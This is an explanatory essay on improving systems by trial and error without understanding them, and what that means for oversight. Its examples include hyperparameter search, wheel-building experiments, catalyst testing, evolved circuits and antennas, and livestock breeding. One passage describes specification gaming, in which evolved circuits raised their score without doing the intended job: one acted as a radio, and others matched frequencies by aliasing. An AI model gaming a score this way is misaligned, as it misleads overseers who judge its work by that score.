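# Improving systems without understanding them, and what this means for oversight

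## What does it mean to improve a system without understanding it?

Engineers, breeders and software developers often improve a system by trying changes and keeping whatever works better, without knowing why it works. Drug companies do much the same when they test one compound after another on mice. The practice is especially common in machine learning, where a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a person has written. It is often very effective, but it puts whoever has to approve the result in an awkward position, because the main argument for the change is a measured score.

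Suppose a team is building a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions into those a doctor should see soon and those that can wait. The program is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets the weights. Before training starts, the team has to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each step of training moves the weights) and the batch size (how many photographs go into each step). The team tries fifty combinations of them. The version now in use gets 902 out of 1,000 photographs right, and combination 37 gets 914. The team adopts combination 37, although nobody can say why it did better. Its learning rate is a little lower than most, but so is that of combination 12, which did badly.

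### The loop

The team has gone once through a four-step loop of varying, scoring, selecting and repeating. It drew fifty combinations from a range it had chosen beforehand, trained the network with each one, counted the correct answers, and selected the highest scorer, combination 37. Next month it will repeat the process and try to beat that combination. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for people who do this work, calls one combination a trial, a group of trials a study, and the range they come from the search space.

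A score is the number a search uses to rank its candidates. Here it is accuracy, but for a cattle breeder it might be milk yield, and for a programmer it might be speed. If S(x) is the score of candidate x, the selection step picks the x with the largest S(x). It uses no other information about x, so the loop can run without an explanation of why x does well.

Blind search means producing variants, scoring them and keeping the best, without knowing why they score well. Some searches are blinder than others. A team tuning a learning rate, for example, chooses the range to search, presumably because rates outside it have failed before. Google advises developers to spend most of their time learning how the settings behave, and comparatively little pursuing the best score. Otherwise, it warns, they will adopt changes that were present in good runs "merely through historical accident". A team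 that follows this advice still varies, scores and selects, but it has reasons for choosing its next trials.

Design means building a system from parts whose roles the builder can state and check. Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* contrasts it with search at length. Most real projects use both. The lesion team designed the web page where doctors upload photographs and searched for the settings of the network behind it.

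Suppose that nearly all the team's photographs came from hospital cameras, and that combination 37 does worse than the old version on pictures from phones. This is a hidden failure, a fault that the tests used to choose and approve a change do not reveal. A hidden failure need not be subtle, and an afternoon of testing on a few hundred phone pictures would expose this one. Design can leave hidden failures too, because an engineer with excellent reasons for every part can still forget about phones. Whether blind search leaves more of them than design does is an empirical question, and the definition should not settle it in advance.

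### Degrees of understanding

A team's understanding of a change can fall anywhere between none and complete.

The lesion team is near the bottom. It knows only that the score rose, not whether the lower learning rate, the batch size, the two together, or the random numbers used to start training caused the rise.

A team knows somewhat more when it knows how the effect varies with the size of the change. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and plotted each rate against the final loss, a measure of the model's error. In models without a certain stabilising component, the loss rose sharply once the rate passed some point, and that point was lower in larger models. A developer with such a curve still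 may not know why training breaks down, but she knows roughly how high she can set the rate, and that a rate that is safe in a small model may not be safe in a large one.

At a higher level of understanding, a team knows which component matters. Teams usually find this out by ablation, which means removing one component and measuring again. The stabilising component in these experiments, qk-layernorm, rescales two sets of numbers that the network then compares. Training at high learning rates failed when Wortsman and colleagues left it out, but with it they could train a model with 1.2 billion weights at the highest rate they tried.

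Researchers can know which component improves a system without knowing why it does, as a well-known case shows. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared eight versions of one layer of a Transformer, all matched for size and computation. Five of them used gating, in which the layer multiplies two streams of numbers together. On text kept out of training, the standard version had a log-perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 1.677, while the two best gated versions reached 1.633 and 1.636. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because in shorter runs, which Shazeer repeated four times each, the gap between the standard layer and the best one was more than ten times the variation between repeats.

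The results suggest that the multiplication matters most. Changing only the activation function, the simple curve a layer applies to its numbers, gained nothing. Multiplying two streams without such a curve lowered the figure to 1.648, a drop about two thirds as large as the best one. Yet the paper's conclusion reads "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work", and credits "divine benevolence". This is a clear example of an unexplained improvement, a change kept because it scored better although nobody can say why.

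Mechanistic understanding is the highest level. It means knowing which parts or causes produce an effect well enough to predict when the effect will fail. Wortsman and colleagues reached this level for one kind of training failure. A Transformer computes numbers called attention logits, which determine how much weight each word gives to each other word. When the logits grow very large, nearly all the weight lands on a single word, and training goes wrong. The researchers noticed that every run whose largest logit passed 10,000 had failed. They fitted a curve to the growth of the logits with model size and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion weights, trained at a learning rate of 0.01 without qk-layernorm, would pass that threshold. They then trained the model, and it failed.

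A fitted curve can be right by accident, so the researchers also forced large logits on a small network directly, without changing its learning rate or size. Its performance began to suffer when the logits reached around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than a stripped-down model with no attention layers. That is good evidence that the large logits themselves do the damage. But this explains only one failure, and the researchers offered only a hypothesis about why the logits grow.

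### Three kinds of ignorance

The lesion team does not know why combination 37 helps, how the finished network tells one lesion from another, or what the network will do with phone pictures. People easily confuse these three kinds of ignorance, partly because they tend to occur together in work on neural networks, but each can occur without the others.

Philosophers of science have names for something close to the first two. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) uses "learning opacity" for our lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. The question of why a lower learning rate helps largely falls under this term. The paper uses "prediction opacity" for our not knowing which patterns in the world the finished network has encoded, such as what it responds to in a photograph.

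In both cases, the trouble is that so many quantities interact, not that developers lack access to them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that developers can record every weight at every step. They think a predictive theory of training is on its way, but report that developers still rely on methods found "largely through trial and error".

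Researchers can learn why a change improves training without learning how the trained network works. Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly explained why gating helps. It analysed a simplified two-layer network in a regime where training speed depends on the condition number of a certain matrix, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A smaller ratio means faster training. With n training examples and d numbers describing each one, the ratio grows like n/d in the ordinary network and like n/d² in the gated one. Gated networks therefore fit their training data faster. In experiments on larger models, gating left the gap between performance on training data and performance on new data about the same. None of this explains how a particular chatbot with gated layers answers a question about income tax.

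A person can also understand a system without knowing why a change improved it. A programmer may be able to read every line of a short program and still not know why swapping two of its loops made it run faster on her machine.

Zittrain (2022) argues in *Intellectual Debt* that when we don't know how something works, it becomes hard to predict how it will cope with unusual situations. One of his examples is an image classifier from Google. Its builders knew how they had built it but not how it got any given picture right. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so that it looked unchanged but the classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence.

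But people can understand every part of a system and still fail to foresee what it will do. Zittrain also describes a used biology book that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller always set the price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other always charged 127.059% of the first one's price. Both rules were simple, but together they raised the price by about 27% with each round, and a biologist eventually found the cheaper copy on sale for just over $1.7 million. This happened because neither seller had thought about what would happen if the other was also using a rule, not because anyone failed to understand a mechanism.

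### Training, validation and held-out data

If nobody can explain a change, most of what anyone knows about it comes from tests, and the value of those tests depends on the data used in them.

Say the lesion team has 10,000 photographs with confirmed diagnoses. It uses 8,000 as training data, to set the weights. Good performance on these proves little, since a network can do well on them by memorising them. The team uses another 1,000 as validation data, to compare the fifty combinations. These are a fairer test, because the weights were never adjusted to fit them. But they are still biased towards combination 37, which the team picked because it did well on them. The best of fifty is likely to have been lucky as well as good (statisticians call this the winner's curse). The team therefore leaves the last 1,000 photographs unused until it has made its choice, then tests combination 37 on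 them once. That score is a better guide to how it will do on similar photographs in future.

That last set is a held-out test, one that played no part in choosing the change it is used to judge. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinctions in its definitions, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training data are used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", validation data are used among other things to tune the non-learnable ones, and testing data provide an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market.

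Whether a test is held out depends on how people use it, so the label can be misleading. Shazeer's text was "heldout" in that no model had trained on it, but anyone who uses those results to pick the best of the eight layers has used it as validation data. A held-out test can also become validation data without anyone deciding that it should. Stein and Raidl describe an ordinary practice in which researchers who get a poor result on the test set adjust the hyperparameters and train again. If they then test on the same photographs, the results begin to influence which hyperparameters they choose. After twenty rounds, the photographs might as well have been validation data from the start.

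If all 10,000 photographs came from hospital cameras, so did the 1,000 held out for the final test. The test helps the team avoid choosing a system that scored well by luck, but however carefully they keep those photographs aside, it can't measure how well the system works on photographs taken with phones.

### What an overseer has to decide

Oversight means that people other than the searcher check a change, decide whether it may be used, and can withdraw it. For the lesion program, these people might be a hospital committee or a regulator. The team gives them combination 37, its score of 914 against 902, and perhaps a held-out result, but no explanation of why it scored higher.

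Besides approving or rejecting the program, the overseer has to decide what it may be used for, what would count as a reason to take it back, and who will watch for that. A score from hospital cameras, for example, may justify use only in hospitals. The AI Act has terms for several of these things. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies, including the conditions of use, and "withdrawal" covers measures to stop a system from reaching the market. A "substantial modification" is, roughly, a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The definition does not depend on whether the provider can explain the change.

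Sometimes "it scored better" is reason enough to accept a change. If the team's program sorted holiday photos, nobody would need a theory to accept twelve more correct answers in a thousand, because mistakes would do little harm, users would notice them, and the team could restore the old version in a minute. A better score can be enough even when the stakes are high. Doctors widely prescribe the wakefulness drug modafinil, though its label lists its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain, who worries about unexplained answers, thinks only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug on such grounds. But drugs are tested in people, which comes close to measuring how they will affect patients, whereas the lesion program was tested on photographs that happened to be available. A missed melanoma might also take months to come to light, and by then the program would have sorted many more pictures.

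An explanation would help the overseer choose which conditions to test. Suppose the team discovered that combination 37 performs best because it makes the network less sensitive to lighting. She would then have some reason to expect the gain to carry over to phones, and would know to ask for pictures taken in bad light. Without the explanation, she has to guess. But if the explanation is wrong, she might test the lighting, find no problem, and not think to check anything else.

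## How far can trial and error go without a theory?

The lesion team could repeat its loop for years without learning why any of its changes worked. People may have improved many tools in much the same way. Researchers call this process cumulative culture, which *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) defines as the improvement of cultural traits over time as innovations build up across individuals and generations. They disagree about how much the toolmakers had to understand. Some think people could make good bows and kayaks because they reasoned unusually well about causes. Others think a bow has too many interacting features for anyone to work out, so people arrived at good ones by keeping small improvements they only half understood. A study of bow makers among the Hadza, one of the last foraging peoples, fits the second view. According to *Cultural evolution* (2021), its results suggest that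 sophisticated technology can evolve "without complete causal understanding".

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that imitates the history of the bow on a small scale.

### The wheel experiment

The apparatus was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel's speed depended on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to set spinning. The wheel also gets a better start when its centre of mass begins high and towards the downhill side. But moving weights outwards to shift the centre of mass raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise between the two.

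The researchers put French university students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and earned more for faster wheels. Everyone after the first in a chain could see the last two configurations the previous student had tried, with their speeds. Students also earned money from their successor's results, so they had a reason to finish on good wheels. After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

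On their last trial, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap in four handovers. The students' understanding did not improve. The first generation averaged 4.60 correct answers out of ten, and the fifth averaged 4.47. "They had no clue about why it works," Derex said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*.

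Another 14 chains did the same task, but each student also wrote a short theory for the next student by completing a sentence that began "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Wheel speed improved no more quickly than in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Fifteen received a theory about inertia alone, 17 a theory about the centre of mass alone, and 18 something irrelevant.

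These partial theories narrowed what people tried. Students who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on questions about inertia, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who had read about the centre of mass showed the reverse. The narrower range of trials probably explains this, because students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding. In this experiment the gain on one quantity roughly offset the loss on the other, but in a system with dozens of relevant quantities, a theory about one could do more harm. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) claim more generally in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* that social learning can preserve useless theories as well as useful ones by steering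 what learners try.

### Did the students really understand so little?

The flat understanding scores are the weakest part of the result. "No difference" was never the right answer to the ten questions, so a student who guessed at random between the two wheels would have averaged five out of ten. The students averaged about four and a half. Some of them probably chose "no difference" because they expected it to be right some of the time, so those answers are weak evidence of what they knew about wheels.

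François Osiurak's group in Lyon noticed this and built its own wheel. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes two longer tests of 24 questions each, without the "no difference" option. This time understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports that understanding rose again in a further experiment, where participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors.

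In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg and marked their written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels, but scores on the ten-pair test had no relation to speed. The researchers call the test flawed because participants practise building wheels and then have to compare them. The theory scores also have a weakness, since a person who has just built a fast wheel can describe it without knowing why it is fast.

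Olivier Morin, a cognitive scientist who took no part in the original study, made a different objection. "Learners do not tinker at random", he told Scientific American. The data support him, since students in both conditions favoured wheels with the centre of mass in the middle or on the upper downhill side, and largely ignored thousands of wheels that would have rolled slowly or not at all. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd reply that they never claimed reasoning plays no role, only that a technology can improve without its users coming to understand it better. This claim is more modest than the one many readers took away, and the Lyon results cast some doubt even on that.

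### Taking the causes away

People might learn about the wheel as a by-product of improving it, so measuring their understanding more carefully would not show how much it contributes to the improvement. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex therefore made understanding impossible for some participants in a later study, *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. They ran two experiments with 450 people each, again in chains of five. Some participants adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four unlabelled sliders and received the payoff the matching wheel would have earned. The rest also used sliders, but the computer had shuffled the payoffs among the settings at random. Repeating a setting still gave the same payoff, but that payoff gave no clue about the payoffs of nearby settings.

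Payoffs rose over the generations even when the computer had shuffled them. In the first experiment, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, with a maximum of 40 pence per trial. So people can improve something by keeping lucky finds, even when there is nothing to understand. But people using the sliders earned about 11 pence more per trial when the payoffs were not shuffled and there was something to understand. Part of this lead was accidental, because many people began by setting all four sliders to the same value, and wheels set that way always roll.

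The second experiment removed this head start by making one weight heavier and rewarding the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. The advantage shrank to about 4 pence, and seemed to come mostly from the first three generations, after which progress levelled off. The best slow wheels closely resembled wheels that did not roll and earned nothing, so a rough idea of what made a wheel slow led people towards failures as well as good wheels. In the first experiment the advantage lasted to the end, so only the second supports the study's summary that causal reasoning helps early and matters less later. Even in the second, the statistical test found no reliable difference in how quickly the groups improved. Watching the wheel roll gave people no advantage over moving unlabelled sliders in either experiment.

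Shuffled payoffs make progress hard because the chance of setting a record falls as more settings are tried. If a chain has tried 24 settings, those and the next new one are all equally likely to be the best, so the next trial has at most a 1 in 25 chance of setting a record. After 99 settings, the chance is at most 1 in 100. A search can beat these odds only if good candidates tend to resemble each other, as they do with real wheels. A blind search therefore benefits from this pattern even if the searcher can't describe it.

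### Twenty thousand catalyst tests

In 1909 Fritz Haber made ammonia, the starting point for artificial fertiliser, by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over osmium at high pressure. The osmium was a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without becoming part of the product. The German chemical company BASF wanted to make ammonia on an industrial scale, but the whole world had only 80 kilograms of osmium, according to *Reactions at Surfaces* (Ertl, 2007). Uranium also worked, but oxygen and water ruined it. Alwin Mittasch, a chemist at BASF, set out to find a cheaper catalyst.

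Mittasch's team varied the main metal and the substances they mixed into it, which chemists call promoters. The company's patent, Badische Anilin- und Soda-Fabrik's *Synthetic Production of Ammonia* (1910), covers iron, nickel and cobalt with compounds of magnesium, aluminium, the alkali metals, the rare earths and many others. A good catalyst had to work quickly and keep working, so each test took a long time. Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, recalled that 24 small test converters ran day and night for years, and that the number of tests reached 20,000. The best catalyst they found was derived from a Swedish iron ore. The first plant opened in 1913, and almost all ammonia plants were still using this type of catalyst when Ertl described it in 2007.

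The team had some theory to guide its search. In an April 1910 patent, the company suggested that the added substances formed a fine skeleton inside the metal, which kept its surface from deteriorating. Bosch, who led the project, said that this "broadly correct idea" had helped the team considerably, though it took many years of study to establish how the mixtures worked.

The central step in the reaction took much longer to explain. In 1974, some sixty years after the first plant opened, the catalysis researcher Paul Emmett concluded that the reaction's speed depended on how nitrogen attached to the iron, but that nobody had settled whether it attached as whole molecules or as single atoms. To simplify the problem, Gerhard Ertl replaced the industrial catalyst with a clean, smooth iron surface in a vacuum chamber and let in measured amounts of gas, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences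 describes in *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2007* (2007).

Ertl found that nitrogen molecules split into atoms on the iron in only about one collision in a million, so this step limits the rate of the whole reaction. The molecules split more readily on some faces of an iron crystal than on others. Potassium, one of the promoters, steadies the molecule on the surface, which makes it more likely to split. Oxides of aluminium and calcium hold the tiny iron particles apart, which is close to the guess in the 1910 patent. Researchers combined the rates of all the steps to calculate how much ammonia an industrial plant would produce, and the results barely differed from the measured yields. But chemists are still working out details of the commercial catalyst. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports that the catalyst's working structure, a porous iron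 with mobile potassium on its surface, forms only during an activation phase before normal production.

Mittasch's tests also did not reveal that the steel would fail in a larger converter. When BASF built one, two steel tubes each ran for 80 hours and then burst. Air had kept the outer walls of the small converters cool, so they had not had this problem. The engineers first suspected the nitrogen, but under a microscope they found that hot hydrogen had entered the steel and removed its carbon, leaving it brittle and cracked. Several remedies failed. Bosch then reasoned that the wall had to both hold in the gas and withstand its pressure, and he used a separate part for each. A thin liner of soft steel held the gas, a strong jacket around it withstood the pressure, and holes in the jacket let out any hydrogen that seeped through the liner.

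That is plainly design, and the catalyst would have been of little use without it. Even after the cause was known, Bosch said, hydrogen was still breaking unprotected iron in unexpected places twenty years later.

### A nozzle made of rings

In the late 1960s Hans-Paul Schwefel, an engineer in Berlin, improved a nozzle by making random changes to its shape. Very hot water entered the nozzle under pressure and partly boiled on the way through, so a mixture of water and steam came out. The theory of such two-phase flows was then too crude for engineers to calculate the best shape.

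Schwefel built the nozzle as a stack of metal rings with holes of different widths, so he could make a new nozzle by exchanging, adding or removing rings instead of machining a whole one. He began with a conventional shape, which narrowed smoothly and then widened. He chose changes at random, measured the thrust to see how efficient the new nozzle was, and kept it if it beat the old one. Efficiency rose from about 55% to about 80%, and the final nozzle had a series of bulging chambers that an engineer would have been unlikely to draw. The procedure did not explain what the chambers did, and Schwefel did not need to know this to choose the nozzle.

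### Experimenting on a running factory

Mittasch and Schwefel experimented on test rigs. In 1957 the statistician George Box, who had worked for the British chemical company ICI, proposed a way to experiment in a factory while it made products for sale. He called it evolutionary operation. The operators vary two or three settings, such as temperature and concentration, by amounts so small that customers would not notice the difference. With two settings, they run the plant at the usual values and at four combinations around them, with each setting a little higher or lower. They cycle through all five repeatedly and keep a running tally of the results.

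They need many repeats because ordinary variation between batches hides the effect of a small change. Suppose the yield typically varies by σ from batch to batch. After n rounds, the operators have 2n batches made at the higher temperature and 2n at the lower one. The difference between the two averages estimates the effect of temperature, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of σ/√n. If σ is one percentage point and the true effect is half a point, it takes 16 rounds, or 80 batches, to bring the standard error down to half the size of the effect. If the operators halve the change in temperature, the effect roughly halves too, and they need four times as many batches.

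Once one combination is clearly better, the managers make it the new standard and start new trials around it. They don't need to know why it is better. But Box also wanted a group of specialists to regularly review the results and suggest what to vary next, so that any explanation they found could guide later trials.

### When trial and error works

Trial and error works best when trials are easy to run. BASF could run 20,000 tests because it used small converters, and Schwefel could reuse the same rings many times. But a trial is often easy to run because it leaves out part of the real system. BASF's tests left out the hot outer wall.

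Feedback should also be quick and reflect what the searcher cares about. Schwefel knew how good a nozzle was as soon as he had measured it, while a cattle breeder may wait years for a bull's daughters to give milk. The delay is dangerous with manioc, a root that many people in the tropics eat. Some varieties release cyanide unless cooks prepare them carefully, and small doses can cause harm over years. A cook who skipped a tedious step might see no ill effects for a long time and conclude that the step was useless.

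Small steps help as long as people can undo them. If a slightly higher temperature lowers the yield, Box's operators can turn it back down for the next batch. Small steps also keep a search close to candidates that already work, which helps only if similar candidates get similar scores. But they are slow, and a search that relies on them can end up at a setting that no small change improves, although a much better one lies further away.

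The searcher also has to survive the failures. A wheel that did not roll cost a student a euro or two in lost earnings. BASF put its first large converter in a reinforced concrete chamber, far from the busy parts of the works, so when the tubes burst, the engineers could examine the pieces and try again. People who stood beside early steam boilers had no such chamber to protect them if a boiler burst.

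Even when all of this holds, the result may work only in conditions like those of the trials. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing its rationale can keep succeeding as long as the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out, or the tool has to do a new job, they will often need to know why the old method worked to adapt it. They could also run new trials, if they notice the change and can still tolerate failures.

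## What does evolution-guided design produce, and where does it fail?

Schwefel improved one nozzle at a time, keeping a random change if the new nozzle beat the old one. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by combining and randomly changing the old ones. Machine-learning developers have used such algorithms to search for neural network structures, and engineers have used them to produce circuits and antennas that few people would have designed. One of those antennas went into space, but some of the circuits stopped working when loaded onto another chip. Breeders have run a slower version of this process on animals and crops for much longer, so their records show what decades of selection on a score can do.

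### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz (a thousand cycles a second) square wave, a signal that flips between two voltages, from a 10 kHz one. Its output had to settle at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other.

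This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, while the slower wave repeats every millisecond, so the circuit had to track an interval about 200,000 times longer than the reaction time of its parts. Thompson writes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that many people thought this was impossible.

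The first step was encoding, which means writing each candidate as a string that the algorithm can alter. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells. Eighteen bits set what each cell did and where its signals went, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. He started with 50 random strings.

Next came scoring. The computer loaded each string onto the chip and fed the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. A device added up the output voltage during each burst. If A is the total for the 1 kHz bursts and B the total for the 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to

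|k₁A − k₂B|

so a circuit did well if its average output differed a lot between the two tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the experiment depended on them. When Thompson set both to 1, small quirks of measurement gave an advantage to circuits that simply passed their input through to the output, and the search never got past them. An earlier score, which looked only at whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, had also failed. It gave no credit for a slight improvement.

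The algorithm copied the best string unchanged and chose parents for the other 49 by rank. On average, the top string had twice as many offspring as one in the middle. The algorithm then applied crossover 70% of the time, cutting two parent strings at the same point and joining the first part of one to the second part of the other. Mutation then flipped an average of 2.7 random bits per string. The computer scored the new population and repeated the process.

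Each circuit took five seconds to score, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and ranked first because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, after which the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

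The waveforms looked absurd because the circuits the algorithm kept used voltages between fully on and fully off. A logic cell is a small group of transistors that amplifies a voltage. Designers follow rules that keep these amplifiers at one extreme or the other, so that they can treat them as ones and zeros, but the algorithm had no such rules.

### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the finished circuit needed. Tracing every path by which a signal could reach the output ruled out about half of the cells and wires. He also used a form of ablation, in which a program fixed one cell after another at a constant value and kept it fixed only if the score did not fall. This left 32 cells that mattered.

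A few of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though none of its neighbours used the value it computed. An engineer who deleted all the unconnected cells would therefore have broken the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected the others through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

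He and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later found that the unconnected cells lay beside or on the paths of signals whose timing was especially delicate. They worked out how a large part of the circuit produced its steady output, but not how the circuit registered the length of a pulse. Gordon and Bentley write in *Evolving Hardware*, a survey of the field, that some of the circuit's mechanisms are still not completely understood.

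Thompson's circuit worked perfectly within about five degrees of 31°C, the range over which the chip's temperature had varied during evolution, although *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes it as working only at the specific temperature of the lab. Thompson also tested the chip at 43°C and 23.5°C. At each extreme, one of the two tones produced an output that was usually right but flickered briefly to the wrong voltage. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on properties such as electrical resistance, which change with heat.

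Performance also depended on the circuit's position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. But another of the fifty circuits came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had fully recovered. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

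### Evolving circuits that tolerate change

Thompson tried to make the circuit robust by including changing conditions in the score. He continued evolving the population on five chips at once, held at the extremes of the temperatures, supply voltages and other conditions he wanted the circuit to withstand. Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. In a similar experiment, Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuit was free to ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock and behaved the same in an ordinary digital simulator as on the chip, so it did not rely on physical quirks that the simulator left out.

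Tolerance of this kind can disappear if the score stops rewarding it. Adrian Stoica, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, evolved a logic gate in simulation at 27°C. Its performance deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180°C, and a second round of evolution at 180°C largely restored it, according to Tech Briefs. But Gordon and Bentley describe experiments in which Stoica's group took circuits that worked perfectly under normal conditions and evolved them for 200 more generations at extreme temperatures. Many then did worse under normal conditions.

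More recent chips show the same sensitivity. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses, on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

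The researchers had also built an oscillator by hand, again without a clock, and its frequency varied between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz across four chips. So some of the sensitivity comes from doing without a clock, however the circuit is designed. But a 6% spread is much milder than no output. A conventional designer gives up some efficiency by using a clock and following the usual rules, but gets a circuit that works on every chip of that model.

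In other experiments, the score itself was the problem. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator but got a circuit that acted as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the measuring instrument. At Bell Labs, the oscillators in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) matched their target frequencies by aliasing, which happens when an instrument samples a fast signal too rarely and so records a slower one. (Aliasing also makes wheels on film seem to turn slowly or backwards.) Both experiments are examples of specification gaming, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

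### An antenna that flew

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three small satellites. The contractor designed one by hand, a helix of four wires that Lohn, Hornby and colleagues used for comparison. The NASA team evolved antennas with two algorithms. One encoded an antenna as a branching set of construction steps, and the other encoded it as a list of numbers. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the team built the best antenna from each algorithm and that both outperformed the contractor's.

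Then the mission planners changed the satellites' orbit, which changed what the antennas had to do. The team adjusted the scoring and ran the algorithms again. Tech Briefs reports that within a month it had built and tested two new prototypes, and one of these went on the spacecraft. That antenna looked like a carelessly bent paper clip, a shape most human designers would never think of, according to NASA's *Evolved Antenna*. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records that the satellites launched on 22 March 2006. They carried the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

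Nobody could explain the purpose of each bend in the wire, but the antenna was much easier to approve than Thompson's circuit would have been, because physicists have excellent equations for how metal radiates and engineers can measure an antenna's signal in every direction that matters. The engineers also knew where the antenna was going, so they could put it through the same tests as any other spacecraft part. The change of orbit would have been a serious problem if nobody had told the engineers, but they knew about it and changed the score accordingly.

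*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (2024) describes a similar case from chip design. Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras designed the metal structures that guide signals in high-frequency wireless chips. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. The team instead treated the metal as a grid of tiny squares, each filled or empty. They trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would handle a signal, then searched for patterns predicted to behave as required. The search took minutes because the network is far faster than a full simulation.

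The resulting patterns look almost random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, told Princeton's news service that people cannot really understand them, but that they can perform better than conventional ones. The software also made mistakes that human designers had to correct. The search had chosen the patterns using predictions alone, so the team's measurements of manufactured chips, including a broadband amplifier, were an important check. In the laboratory, the amplifier worked over a wide range of frequencies, but these tests give little evidence of how such a chip would hold up over years in a phone.

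### Breeding for growth and milk

Breeders have been selecting on a score for much longer than engineers, and the broiler, a chicken raised for meat, shows how large the effect can be. In *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three kinds of chicken. Two came from lines that researchers had kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial bird from 2005. At eight weeks, the 1957, 1978 and 2005 birds averaged 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. Since the feed and housing were the same, breeding accounts for nearly all of the difference.

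The gains came with harmful side effects. In *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, Rauw and colleagues (1998) drew on more than 100 studies of broilers, pigs and dairy cattle, and found that highly productive animals were more prone to a range of physical and behavioural problems. They suggested that because an animal's resources are limited, selection that directs more of them to growth or milk leaves less for everything else.

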